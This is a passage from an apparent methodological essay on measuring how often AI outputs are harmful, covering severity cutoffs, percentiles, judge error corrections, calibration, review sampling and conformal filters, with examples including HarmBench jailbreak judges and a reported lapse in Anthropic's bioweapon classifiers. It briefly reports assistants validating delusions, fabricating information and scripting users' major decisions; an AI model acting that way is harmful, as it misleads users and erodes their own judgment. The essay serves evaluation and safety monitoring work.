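A reader also objected that a judge could easily misread one harmless conversation in 1,000, so false alarms alone might account for the rate. The reader added that "severe" has no sharp boundary and many cases fall near it, and that good advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of deciding alone might be far more common than anything severe.

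The check on the judge doesn't settle these doubts. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three risks and four related factors such as emotional attachment. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%. The 96% is not very reassuring, because it would include any moderate case that the judge called severe. Action distortion has about 53 moderate cases for every severe one, so rating one in 53 of those moderate cases as severe would double the severe rate. For reality distortion, about one in five moderate cases would have to be rated severe to double the rate. Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a false-alarm rate near one in 1,000.

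All of these are rates of potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They treat this as a lower bound because people who later regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

### Reading the cutoff off the rubric

The most direct method is to place the cutoff at the lowest level whose description includes unacceptable behavior. In this study's rubric, an AI that validates questionable beliefs is rated moderate, and one that confirms a delusion is rated severe. Readers who disagree with the cutoff can still tell which behavior the rate includes.

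The method depends on the rubric's wording. Severe reality distortion also includes fabricated information, so an invented reference in a school essay could get the same rating as a confirmed delusion. The rubric also defines severity differently for each of the three kinds of risk. Severe action distortion requires a user to hand over many decisions across different areas of life, so the case of someone who let Claude script the one message that ended a marriage might be rated moderate. This probably helps explain why severe action distortion is so rare, and it makes comparisons between the kinds of risk doubtful. The method doesn't work on a ten-point scale whose middle levels have no descriptions.

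### Matching human labels

An evaluator can instead ask people which outputs are harmful and choose the cutoff that best reproduces their answers. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, did something similar for STOU, a test of assistants that see what the user sees, as smart glasses do. Part of the test measures whether a model understands why a request is harmful. GPT-4.1 scores the model's explanation on a five-point scale, and a score of 3 or more counts as understanding if the model also identified what the user wanted to do.

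To choose the cutoff, Han and colleagues had three people label each of 225 answers and took the majority label. They then compared cutoffs by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of true cases that the judge catches) and specificity (the share of other cases that it does not flag). A cutoff of 3 had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.894. That figure is slightly inflated because they chose and tested the cutoff on the same answers, but the effect is probably small because they had so few cutoffs to compare.

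More seriously, the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy can give a badly wrong estimate of prevalence. In the following made-up example, people labelled 1,000 outputs and found 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| Cutoff | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Measured prevalence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 135 | 23.0% | 0.900 |
| 6 | 90 | 63 | 15.3% | 0.915 |
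| 7 | 80 | 20 | 10.0% | 0.889 |
| 8 | 60 | 5 | 6.5% | 0.797 |

A cutoff of 6 gives the highest balanced accuracy, but it gives an estimated prevalence of 15.3% when the true figure is 10%. A cutoff of 7 gives exactly 10%, because it misses 20 harmful outputs and flags 20 harmless ones. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) calls such a cutoff prevalence-matched and recommends it for studies of how common a condition is, but not for diagnosing individual patients.

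The two kinds of error cancel only if the share of harmful outputs is about the same in the new outputs as in the labelled ones. Suppose the evaluator keeps the cutoff of 7 and moves to ordinary traffic, where 1% of outputs are harmful. The judge still catches 80% of the harmful outputs and flags 2.2% of the harmless ones, so the measured prevalence is 3%, three times the true rate. A cutoff of 8 would give a closer estimate, about 1.2%. This mismatch is likely to be common because labelled sets usually contain extra harmful examples, as Sharma and colleagues' did.

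### Weighing misses against false alarms

If the cutoff decides what happens to each output, such as whether a filter blocks it, the losses from the two possible errors should determine the cutoff. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the loss from missing a harmful output, and F the loss from flagging a harmless one.

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not flagging = p × M

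Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

flag if p > F / (F + M)

This is the standard rule in cost-sensitive learning (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That threshold implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

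In the made-up example, 10 of the 53 outputs that score exactly 6 are harmful (19%), as are 5 of the 77 that score exactly 5 (6%). If missing a harmful output is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the rule is to flag any output whose probability of being harmful is above 1/11, or 9%, so the cutoff should be 6. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the cutoff rises to 7. If flagging a harmless output is three times as bad as missing a harmful one, the threshold is 75% and the cutoff is 8.

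Balanced accuracy contains a cost ratio too, though evaluators rarely state it. Choosing the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy is the same as minimising total cost when

M / F = (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of outputs that are harmful. At a prevalence of 10%, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. At 0.1%, it counts as much as 999. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes this criticism of Youden's J, a medical index that is just balanced accuracy on a different scale, and doubts that the implied ratio matches what decision makers want.

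The cost rule needs a probability, so it suits the Perspective API's probability scores better than severity ratings. On a probability scale, the 0.5 cutoff in the 2020 toxicity tests implies that missing a toxic text is exactly as bad as flagging a harmless one. To use the rule with severity ratings, evaluators must first convert them to probabilities using a labelled sample like the one above, and the conversion changes with the prevalence of harm.

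No calculation can determine how bad each kind of error is. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025), on medical tests, calls the choice of which error matters more a clinical decision, not a statistical one. For an AI model, the answer depends on the harm. A developer might accept many false alarms to stop one set of instructions for a weapon, but few to stop one rude remark. The best cutoff for a filter can also be the wrong one for reporting prevalence. In the example, an evaluator who blocks outputs at a cutoff of 6 and publishes the share blocked as the prevalence would overstate it by half.

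### Using the customary number

Many cutoffs are conventions, such as a probability of 0.5 or a round number like Bloom's 7 out of 10. A convention lets readers compare studies, and nobody can adjust it to improve a result. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* (2026) fixes a cutoff of 0.5 in advance as a neutral reference point and states that this is not a universal boundary for treating patients.

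Such openness seems to be rare. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (2023) found 67 studies that had divided a continuous measurement into categories, and 56 of them gave no reason for doing so. Without an agreed convention, researchers use many different cutoffs for the same measurement. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) cites a review that found 19 different cutoffs for one measurement of breast tumours.

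For a prevalence report, the best basis for a cutoff is the rubric's definitions of its scores, with human labels used to check whether the judge applies them as written. For a filter or an alarm, the cutoff should depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A conventional cutoff is a reasonable fallback if the evaluator says that it was chosen by convention.

### What a single cutoff throws away

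Any cutoff turns a graded score into a yes or no. Royston and colleagues report that splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median keeps about 65% of the statistical efficiency, which is like discarding a third of the data. For an exponential distribution, which is heavily skewed, the split keeps 48%.

Harm cutoffs are usually far above the median, where the loss is larger. For small shifts in normally distributed scores,

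efficiency = φ(z)² / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of outputs past the cutoff, z is the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The efficiency is 64% if half of the outputs are past the cutoff, 34% if a tenth are, and 7% if one in 100 is. If 1% of outputs are past the cutoff, counting them in a sample of 1,000 therefore detects a general shift in harm about as well as the full scores of 72 outputs would.

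This loss applies when all the scores move together. If a safety fix removes only the worst outputs, the ordinary scores hardly change, and a count of outputs above a high cutoff may show the improvement better than an average would.

A cutoff also distorts comparisons between individual outputs. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that a cutoff makes people just either side of it look very different when they are very similar. A harm cutoff of 7 does the same to outputs that score 6 and 7. Altman and Royston add that using four or five groups instead of two can make the loss of information quite small.

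### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results

Evaluators should not try several cutoffs and report the one that shows the clearest difference. Cancer researchers did this for years with tumour measurements. They tried every possible cutoff, compared the survival of patients above and below each one, and kept the cutoff with the lowest P-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one).

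Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against this practice in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, and Altman (1998) summarises the problem in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*. When no difference exists, the method finds one about 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%, because each extra cutoff tried adds another chance of a false positive. A P-value of 0.002 at the chosen cutoff is equivalent to only about 0.05 after correction. In one breast cancer study that Altman rechecked, correction raised the reported P-values from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06.

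Searching the data for the best cutoff also inflates the size of the effect. Royston and colleagues searched for the best age cutoff among 207 patients with a liver disease. With the cutoff they found, 65 years, older patients appeared to have 4.2 times the risk of death of younger patients. When they instead chose the cutoff on a random half of the patients and applied it to the other half, the median ratio over 50 splits was 1.8.

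*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) deliberately reproduces the problem in three groups of brain tumour patients. In two groups, searching for the best cutoff gave P-values of 0.0041 and 0.0295, which rose to 0.094 and 0.498 after correction. In the third, the best cutoff made high TMEM164 activity look protective instead of dangerous.

The same thing can happen with harm scores. A ten-point rubric has nine useful cutoffs, from 2 to 10. If two models are equally harmful and an evaluator tests the difference between them at all nine, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding could approach 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The actual chance would be lower because neighbouring cutoffs count many of the same outputs, but it would still be above 5%.

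Using the data to choose a cutoff is sometimes harmless. Han and colleagues chose theirs to match human verdicts, not to separate one model from another, so their choice shouldn't create false differences between models. A percentile fixed beforehand also avoids this problem. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012) notes that splitting at the median or another percentile chosen in advance adds no bias.

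### P95, P99 or something higher

A percentile level is also a cutoff, but on the share of outputs instead of the score. In the Claude study, all three kinds of risk have a P95 of "none", a P99 of "mild" and a P99.9 of "moderate". An evaluator could use any of these levels to describe the same week of conversations, but none would distinguish the three kinds or reach a severe case.

Evaluators mostly seem to use 95 and 99 because other fields do. A better-founded choice starts from how many outputs the model will produce. If V is the number of outputs a day and A is the number of harmful ones that the developer would tolerate, then

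level = 1 − A / V

A service that produces a million replies a day and can tolerate 1,000 rude ones should look at P99.9. If it can tolerate only ten replies with dangerous instructions, it should look at P99.999. The more serious the harm, the fewer such replies the service should tolerate and the higher the percentile level should be.

The size of the test pulls the other way, because a high level leaves few outputs to learn from.

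| Level | Outputs past it per million | Outputs past it in a test of 1,000 | Test size that leaves 100 past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P95 | 50,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| P99 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| P99.9 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| P99.99 | 100 | 0.1 on average | 1,000,000 |

With 100 outputs past the level, the count has a standard error of about 10%, and with ten it has one of about 32%. A test of 1,000 outputs can therefore say something about P95 and a little about P99, but a large service may need to know about P99.99. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion, and every one of them would be past P99.9. (Fitting a curve to the tail can help, but the evaluator must then decide where the tail begins, which involves the same trade-off.)

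The level also has to suit the test prompts. Suppose one real prompt in 100 is as hard as those in the test, and the others never produce harm. The worst 0.1% of real outputs then corresponds to the worst 10% of test outputs, so P90 on the test corresponds to P99.9 in real use. An evaluator who reported P99.9 on the test would be describing the worst one in 100,000 real outputs.

Once a developer has decided how many harmful outputs it will tolerate, a percentile adds little, because requiring P99.9 to be below the harm cutoff just limits prevalence to 0.1%.

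### When rankings survive a change of cutoff

In at least one careful study, the choice of cutoffs mattered less for ranking models than for measuring rates. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how well 27 models judge personality from short videos. To succeed on a video, a model must rate the person's traits correctly, explain the ratings well, and find the behaviour that supports them. Each of these three tests has its own cutoff. Kang and colleagues tried three values for each cutoff and ranked the models under all 27 combinations.

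The rankings barely changed, and their rank correlation with the ranking under the default cutoffs was between 0.925 and 1. The top three commercial models and the top three open models stayed the same in 21 of the 27 combinations. The six exceptions all used the strictest requirement for explanations, a judge score of 8 out of 10 instead of 7 or 6. Under that requirement, the best model's success rate was about 4.7%, compared with 33.5% under the defaults, and the rankings became noisy.

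This is good evidence that a reasonable change of cutoff need not reorder a leaderboard, but it applies only partly to harm. The 27 models had default success rates from 0% to 33.5%, and gaps that large are hard to reverse. The models a buyer is choosing between may be much closer. Harm rates are also usually a few per cent or less, similar to the rates in the strict setting where the rankings became unstable. Even when the rankings were stable, the best model's rate fell by a factor of seven.

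A ranking can change only if the exceedance curves cross. If one model's curve is below another's everywhere, that model has the lower prevalence at every cutoff, and none of its percentiles is higher than the other model's. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If the curves cross, as those for reality and action distortion do, the order depends on the cutoff, and an evaluator who reports only one point hides this.

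### Fixing one cutoff and publishing the rest

The simplest protection against choosing a cutoff because it gives a flattering result is to write down the main cutoff, and the reason for it, before scoring any outputs from the models under comparison. The cutoff may still be a poor one, so readers also need to see the results at other cutoffs.

Reporting rates at several severity levels makes the results depend less on the choice of a single cutoff. The Claude study reports three levels, and how action distortion ranks against the other two risks changes with the level, which a single rate would have hidden. With a finer scale, an evaluator can publish the full exceedance curve, so that readers aren't limited to one cutoff or percentile level. The curve should include an uncertainty interval, because its far end may be based on only a handful of outputs.

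Publishing a whole curve could tempt people to quote whichever point suits them. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) plots its results for probability thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but, to address a similar risk, commits in advance to interpreting only those from 0.05 to 0.30. An evaluator of harm could likewise publish the whole curve and specify in advance which point decides whether the model passes.

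Raw scores are more useful still, because other researchers can calculate any summary from them. Kang and colleagues promise to release their score for each video so that others can apply different cutoffs. Private conversations are harder to share, but a developer can often release the scores without the text. Each score should come with a code identifying its prompt, so that readers can account for repeated samples of the same prompt when they calculate an interval.

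## How do judge errors change rates and percentiles?

Every figure so far was calculated as if the judge's scores were correct, but judges make mistakes. When harm is rare, a judge that is right 99% of the time can report eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of the outputs it scores as most harmful may be harmless.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

As before, sensitivity (or recall) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags at a given harm cutoff, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. If π is the true prevalence, then

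reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term is the harm that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

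| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of outputs, and only 8% of those are harmful. The correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

Without the correction, improvements are hard to see. If a safety fix cuts the true rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reported rate falls from 1.45% to 1.09%, so an 80% reduction looks like a 25% one. If the developer then removes the remaining harm, the reported rate is still 1%.

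### False alarms in the tail

The 1,000 outputs that the judge scored as worst, which make up the worst 1%, all come from the 1,089 it flagged. P99 is therefore at or above the harm cutoff. Only one output in 1,000 is actually harmful, so an error-free judge would put P99 below the cutoff. At most 90 of the 1,000 worst-scored outputs are harmful, whereas a perfect ranking would include all 100 harmful outputs.

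Judge errors distort the results more at P99.9. The worst 0.1% is 100 outputs, all of which would be harmful if the judge were perfect. If this judge's false alarms have the same range of scores as real harm, only about eight of the 100 would be harmful, and a tail mean would mostly describe harmless outputs that the judge misclassified. A higher percentile does help if the false alarms are mostly borderline cases just past the cutoff, but an evaluator would have to read some of them to find out.

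A percentile is also harder to correct than a prevalence. The prevalence correction above needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity at only one cutoff. To correct P99, the evaluator needs both at every cutoff where the percentile might lie, in order to correct the exceedance curve and find where it falls to 1%. Labelled examples are usually scarcest at the severe end of that curve.

### Why the correction becomes unstable

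When harm is rare, the correction takes the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers. In the example, it subtracts a false-positive rate of 1% from a reported rate of 1.09%, so a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the result. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99% but the true figure is 98.9%, the judge reports 1.19% and the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, about twice the true prevalence. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the corrected prevalence is slightly below zero.

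Specificity is estimated from a sample of harmless outputs that people have labelled. With 1,000 such outputs, the estimate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The corrected prevalence then has a standard error of at least 0.35 points, more than three times the rate being measured. Reducing the corrected prevalence's standard error to 0.03 points would take about 140,000 labelled outputs. If people labelled 140,000 random outputs instead, counting the harmful ones without using the judge would give a more precise estimate, with a standard error below 0.01 points.

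Judge errors add noise even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. With 10,000 outputs, the corrected prevalence has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for an error-free judge.

Errors in the judge's estimated specificity matter little when harm is common. At a true rate of 20%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity changes the corrected prevalence by about 0.09 points. The correction is therefore useful for tests built from difficult prompts, but it is nearly useless for ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, unless the specificity is extremely high and well measured.

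### Four judges and 596 answers

Published figures on judge errors vary widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. The answers came from the validation set of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, and three people had labelled each one. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models instructed to answer yes or no.

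Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy, but not the false-positive rate. For the dedicated classifier, the false-positive rate can be calculated from its precision (0.835), recall (0.974) and accuracy (0.901).

harmful answers missed = (1 − 0.974) × H = 0.026H

harmless answers flagged = 0.974H × (1 − 0.835) / 0.835 = 0.192H

Together these errors make up 9.9% of the 596 answers, or 59 answers, so H is about 270. That leaves 326 harmless answers, of which the classifier flagged 52, or 16%. The same steps give the other judges' false-positive rates. The last two columns compare the rate each judge would report for these answers, 45% of which are harmful, with the rate it would report if only 0.1% were harmful.

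| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported when 45% are harmful | Reported when 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% | 0.6% |

The reported rate for the same 596 answers ranges from 3% to 53%. Some of the low recall may be because Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger judge models may do much better.

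At a true rate of 0.1%, the dedicated classifier would flag 160 harmless outputs for every harmful one. That ratio is almost certainly too high for ordinary use, because the harmless answers in HarmBench's set are replies to harmful requests, including failed jailbreaks, and many probably look a lot like harmful ones. A recipe or routine code is much easier to recognize as harmless. Someone would have to label a sample of ordinary outputs to find out how much lower the false-positive rate is on them. The HarmBench figure is also too imprecise to use in the correction, because it comes from only 326 harmless answers and has a standard error of 2 percentage points, 20 times a true rate of 0.1%.

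Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. On these answers, that changes the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how common harm is. If only 0.1% of outputs were harmful, the classifier would report 16%, and the same multiplication would reduce that only to 13%. The correction also doesn't account for harm the judge misses, which Gao acknowledges is the main problem with the three general-purpose models.

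### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

If the aim is to compare models, a biased judge may still be good enough, as long as it is biased in the same way for all of them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the formula for the reported rate. Writing it out for two models and subtracting gives

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

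Subtracting one measured rate from another cancels the false alarms and leaves the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is balanced accuracy on another scale. A J of 0.8 shrinks every difference by a fifth, and a J of 0.2 shrinks it by four fifths. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. Precision, F1 (a common average of precision and recall) and plain accuracy all change with the share of harmful examples in the labelled set, so ranking judges by them can select the wrong one.

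A simulation ran 100,000 comparisons, each with three judges and five models. In 75% of them, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

The argument leaves out noise, which matters a lot when harm is rare. False alarms cancel on average, but their number still varies from sample to sample. In a hypothetical example, two judges score 10,000 outputs from each of two models, whose true rates are 0.1% and 0.5%.

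| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.850 |
| Reported difference between the models | 0.34 points | 0.28 points |
| Standard error of that difference | 0.32 points | 0.08 points |

Judge X has the higher balanced accuracy and shows a slightly larger difference, but that difference is not distinguishable from chance. The difference Judge Y shows is easily distinguishable from chance, and Y would need only about an eleventh as many outputs as X to be equally informative.

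The simulation doesn't cover this case. Its models had true rates between 1% and 50%, and its judges' sensitivities and false-positive rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%, so most of the judges were far worse than any an evaluator would use. Even in one of Collot and colleagues' examples, where 8.3% of outputs are violations, the judge they prefer has little advantage. Its balanced accuracy is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the other judge, but its extra false alarms add so much noise that the two would need almost the same number of outputs to detect a given small difference. When harm is rare, specificity should count for more than it does in balanced accuracy.

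The cancellation also requires the judge to make errors at the same rate for every model. Collot and colleagues note that language models sometimes favour outputs from related models. If a judge's false-positive rate were 1.0% for one model and 1.4% for another, equally safe model, their measured rates would differ by about 0.4 percentage points.

### Calibrating scores before applying a cutoff

Many judges give a graded score and are consistently too harsh or too lenient, which moves outputs across a fixed cutoff. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this bias with student essays instead of harmful outputs. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models performed similarly on the usual test, correlation with human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on average, one model scored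 the essays 30 points higher than people did, and another scored them 189 points lower.

To correct for judge errors, evaluators can have people score a small set of essays, compare those scores with the judge's, and adjust the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays and a pass mark of 600. The table shows the results on other essays for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. An average offset adds the same number of points to every judge score. Equipercentile calibration replaces each judge score with the human score that has the same rank. All figures are shares of all essays.

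| Calibration | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Misclassified | Error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% | −55 points |
| Average offset | 10% | 16% | 26% | +6 points |
| Equipercentile | 14% | 14% | 28% | 0 points |

After the offset, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Part of that may be due to errors in the human scores, which came from online correction platforms. The overall pass rate was only 6 percentage points off, and equipercentile calibration made it exactly right but misclassified more essays. A calibrated judge can therefore give a usable prevalence even when its verdicts on individual outputs are poor. The errors cancel only while the mix of outputs stays the same, as with the prevalence-matched cutoffs described earlier.

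Calibrating a judge is harder when the harm is rare. A random set of 100 outputs contains on average one from the worst 1%, so the adjustment would be based almost entirely on ordinary outputs. It might be wrong for severe ones, because a judge's harshness can vary along the scale. Sunkavalli checked four sets of English essays and found that judges marked better essays more harshly than weaker ones in two sets and less harshly in another.

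Calibration also stops being valid when the judge changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average essay score by 133 points. In a harm evaluation, a shift like that could look like a sudden change in the tested model. Sunkavalli studied five version changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

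### Reading the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest

The most dependable remedy is to let the judge decide what people read, and to let people decide what counts as harmful. Reviewers read all the flagged outputs, or a random part of them, and also a random sample of the unflagged ones. Then

prevalence = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is the share of outputs that the judge flagged, a is the share of flagged outputs that reviewers find harmful, and b is the same share for unflagged outputs. The formula doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so there is nothing to carry over from a benchmark.

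In the earlier example, reviewers would read 1,089 flagged outputs and find 90 harmful. Suppose they also read 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, which would happen about three times in four. By the rule of three, at most 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, so the prevalence among all 100,000 outputs is between 0.09% and 0.19%. If they instead read 4,089 outputs chosen at random, they would find about four harmful ones, and the interval would be 0.03% to 0.25%.

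Without the random sample, the review shows how many of the judge's alarms are false but not how much harm the judge missed, so it gives only a lower limit on the rate of harm. Evaluators may be tempted to skip the sample because reviewing it usually turns up nothing.

The evaluator can also use the reviewers' scores instead of the judge's to compute a tail percentile or tail mean. Each output from the random sample then gets a weight equal to the number of unflagged outputs it represents, about 33 in this example. A single severe output in that sample would move the estimate a lot, which is reasonable because the evaluator knows little about the judge's misses.

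### Anthropic's review of contractor chats

Anthropic used a review of this kind in 2026, after discovering a gap in its safeguards. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that normally block its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The fault had also switched off the logging of alerts, so Anthropic had to review the transcripts.

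Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, read every message a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same breakdown of these transcripts as The Next Web.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers as a test) | 378 |
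| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

Without the review, the count of 1,197 would have been a badly misleading measure of misuse. Most of the flagged transcripts may well have contained dangerous material, but people had requested it as part of their job. No correction for the judge's sensitivity and specificity would remove this kind of false alarm, because it doesn't come from the judge misreading a text.

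The review is less informative about misuse that the judge did not flag. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions a check of unflagged transcripts. Even if a random sample of 3,000 exchanges contained no harm, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 133,000 harmful exchanges in total. The red-teaming exercises offer a better test. Anthropic could estimate Sonnet 5's sensitivity, at least for similar requests, by counting how many of the transcripts known to contain dangerous requests it flagged.

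Setting aside most of the red-teaming transcripts is also a weak point. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's chats would be among the 378. If all 30 that staff read were innocent, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning.

### Setting a filter from human scores

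Human scores can also be used to set a filter that keeps the remaining harm within a limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for tail means and percentiles. The model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and a machine judge scores them. The filter discards every candidate that scores at or above a threshold, and the user sees one of the others. If none is left, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.

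To choose the threshold, people score all the candidates for a set of calibration prompts. For each possible threshold, the developer takes the worst human score among the surviving candidates for each prompt, and calculates the tail mean of these scores over the prompts. The developer then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

estimated tail mean + 1.645 × standard error ≤ limit

and for which every stricter threshold satisfies it too. With 95% confidence, the tail mean of human scores on new prompts will then be within the limit. This holds however badly the machine judge agrees with people. A poor judge makes the filter wasteful, because it has to discard many good answers to be sure of removing the bad ones.

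The 95% figure is approximate, and becomes more accurate as the number of calibration prompts grows. Bounds on the whole curve, like those Zollo and colleagues used, hold at any sample size but are stricter than necessary. In tests with 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, all versions kept the tail mean within the limit, and the new one discarded the fewest answers. But the tests used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it as the machine judge. The most extreme tail tested was the worst 10%, which is much easier to estimate than the worst 1%.

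The method also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption by adjusting the threshold after every prompt:

penalty = c + max(R − c, 0) / (1 − q)

new threshold = old threshold − γ × (penalty − limit)

Here R is the worst human score among the answers that passed the filter, q is the tail level, γ sets the size of the steps, and c is a running estimate of the percentile at level q. With a well-chosen c, the average penalty equals the tail mean. For example, suppose q is 0.85, the limit is 0.1, and γ and c are both 0.05. After a harmless answer, the penalty is 0.05 and the threshold loosens by 0.0025. After an answer that scores 0.5, the penalty is 3.05 and the threshold tightens by 0.1475, which takes 59 harmless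 answers to undo.

Chen and colleagues prove that the tail mean over a long run ends up at or below the limit, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. In tests where the answers became more toxic over time, the tail mean stayed close to the limit, while a fixed threshold was much stricter than necessary. These tests again used simulated human scores. In real use, people would have to score answers continually, and the filter could only react after a harmful answer got through.

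The proof is also weak for extreme tails. To guarantee that the tail mean is within 0.1 of the limit on a scale from 0 to 1, the proof requires roughly 25,000 prompts if the tail is the worst 15%, but more than 600 million if it is the worst 1%.

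## Can harm rarer than anything in the sample be estimated?

Evaluators can estimate rates of harm that are too low to show up in a test, sometimes to within a factor of ten. Every method relies on an assumption in place of the missing examples, such as that the worst scores follow a straight line, or that a less safe model fails in the same ways as the model being tested. When the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of 50 or more.

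Such low rates matter because popular models answer so many requests that a one-in-a-million failure can happen every day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures, and assumes that requests are independent. The expected number is the same without that assumption, but if failures cluster, perhaps because many people copy the same jailbreak, there may be none for weeks and then dozens in a day.

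By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about three million harmless outputs, with no harmful ones among them, to show that a rate is below one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

Harm can be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare, or because a common prompt causes it only once in 100,000 tries. The query-level harm probability, the chance that a single answer to a given prompt is harmful, helps tell these cases apart. It also helps distinguish between prompts that have produced only safe answers so far, because one may have a harm probability of one in 1,000 and another of one in a billion.

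An evaluator can estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt by sampling many answers to that prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the evaluator can also calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, without the model having to write it.

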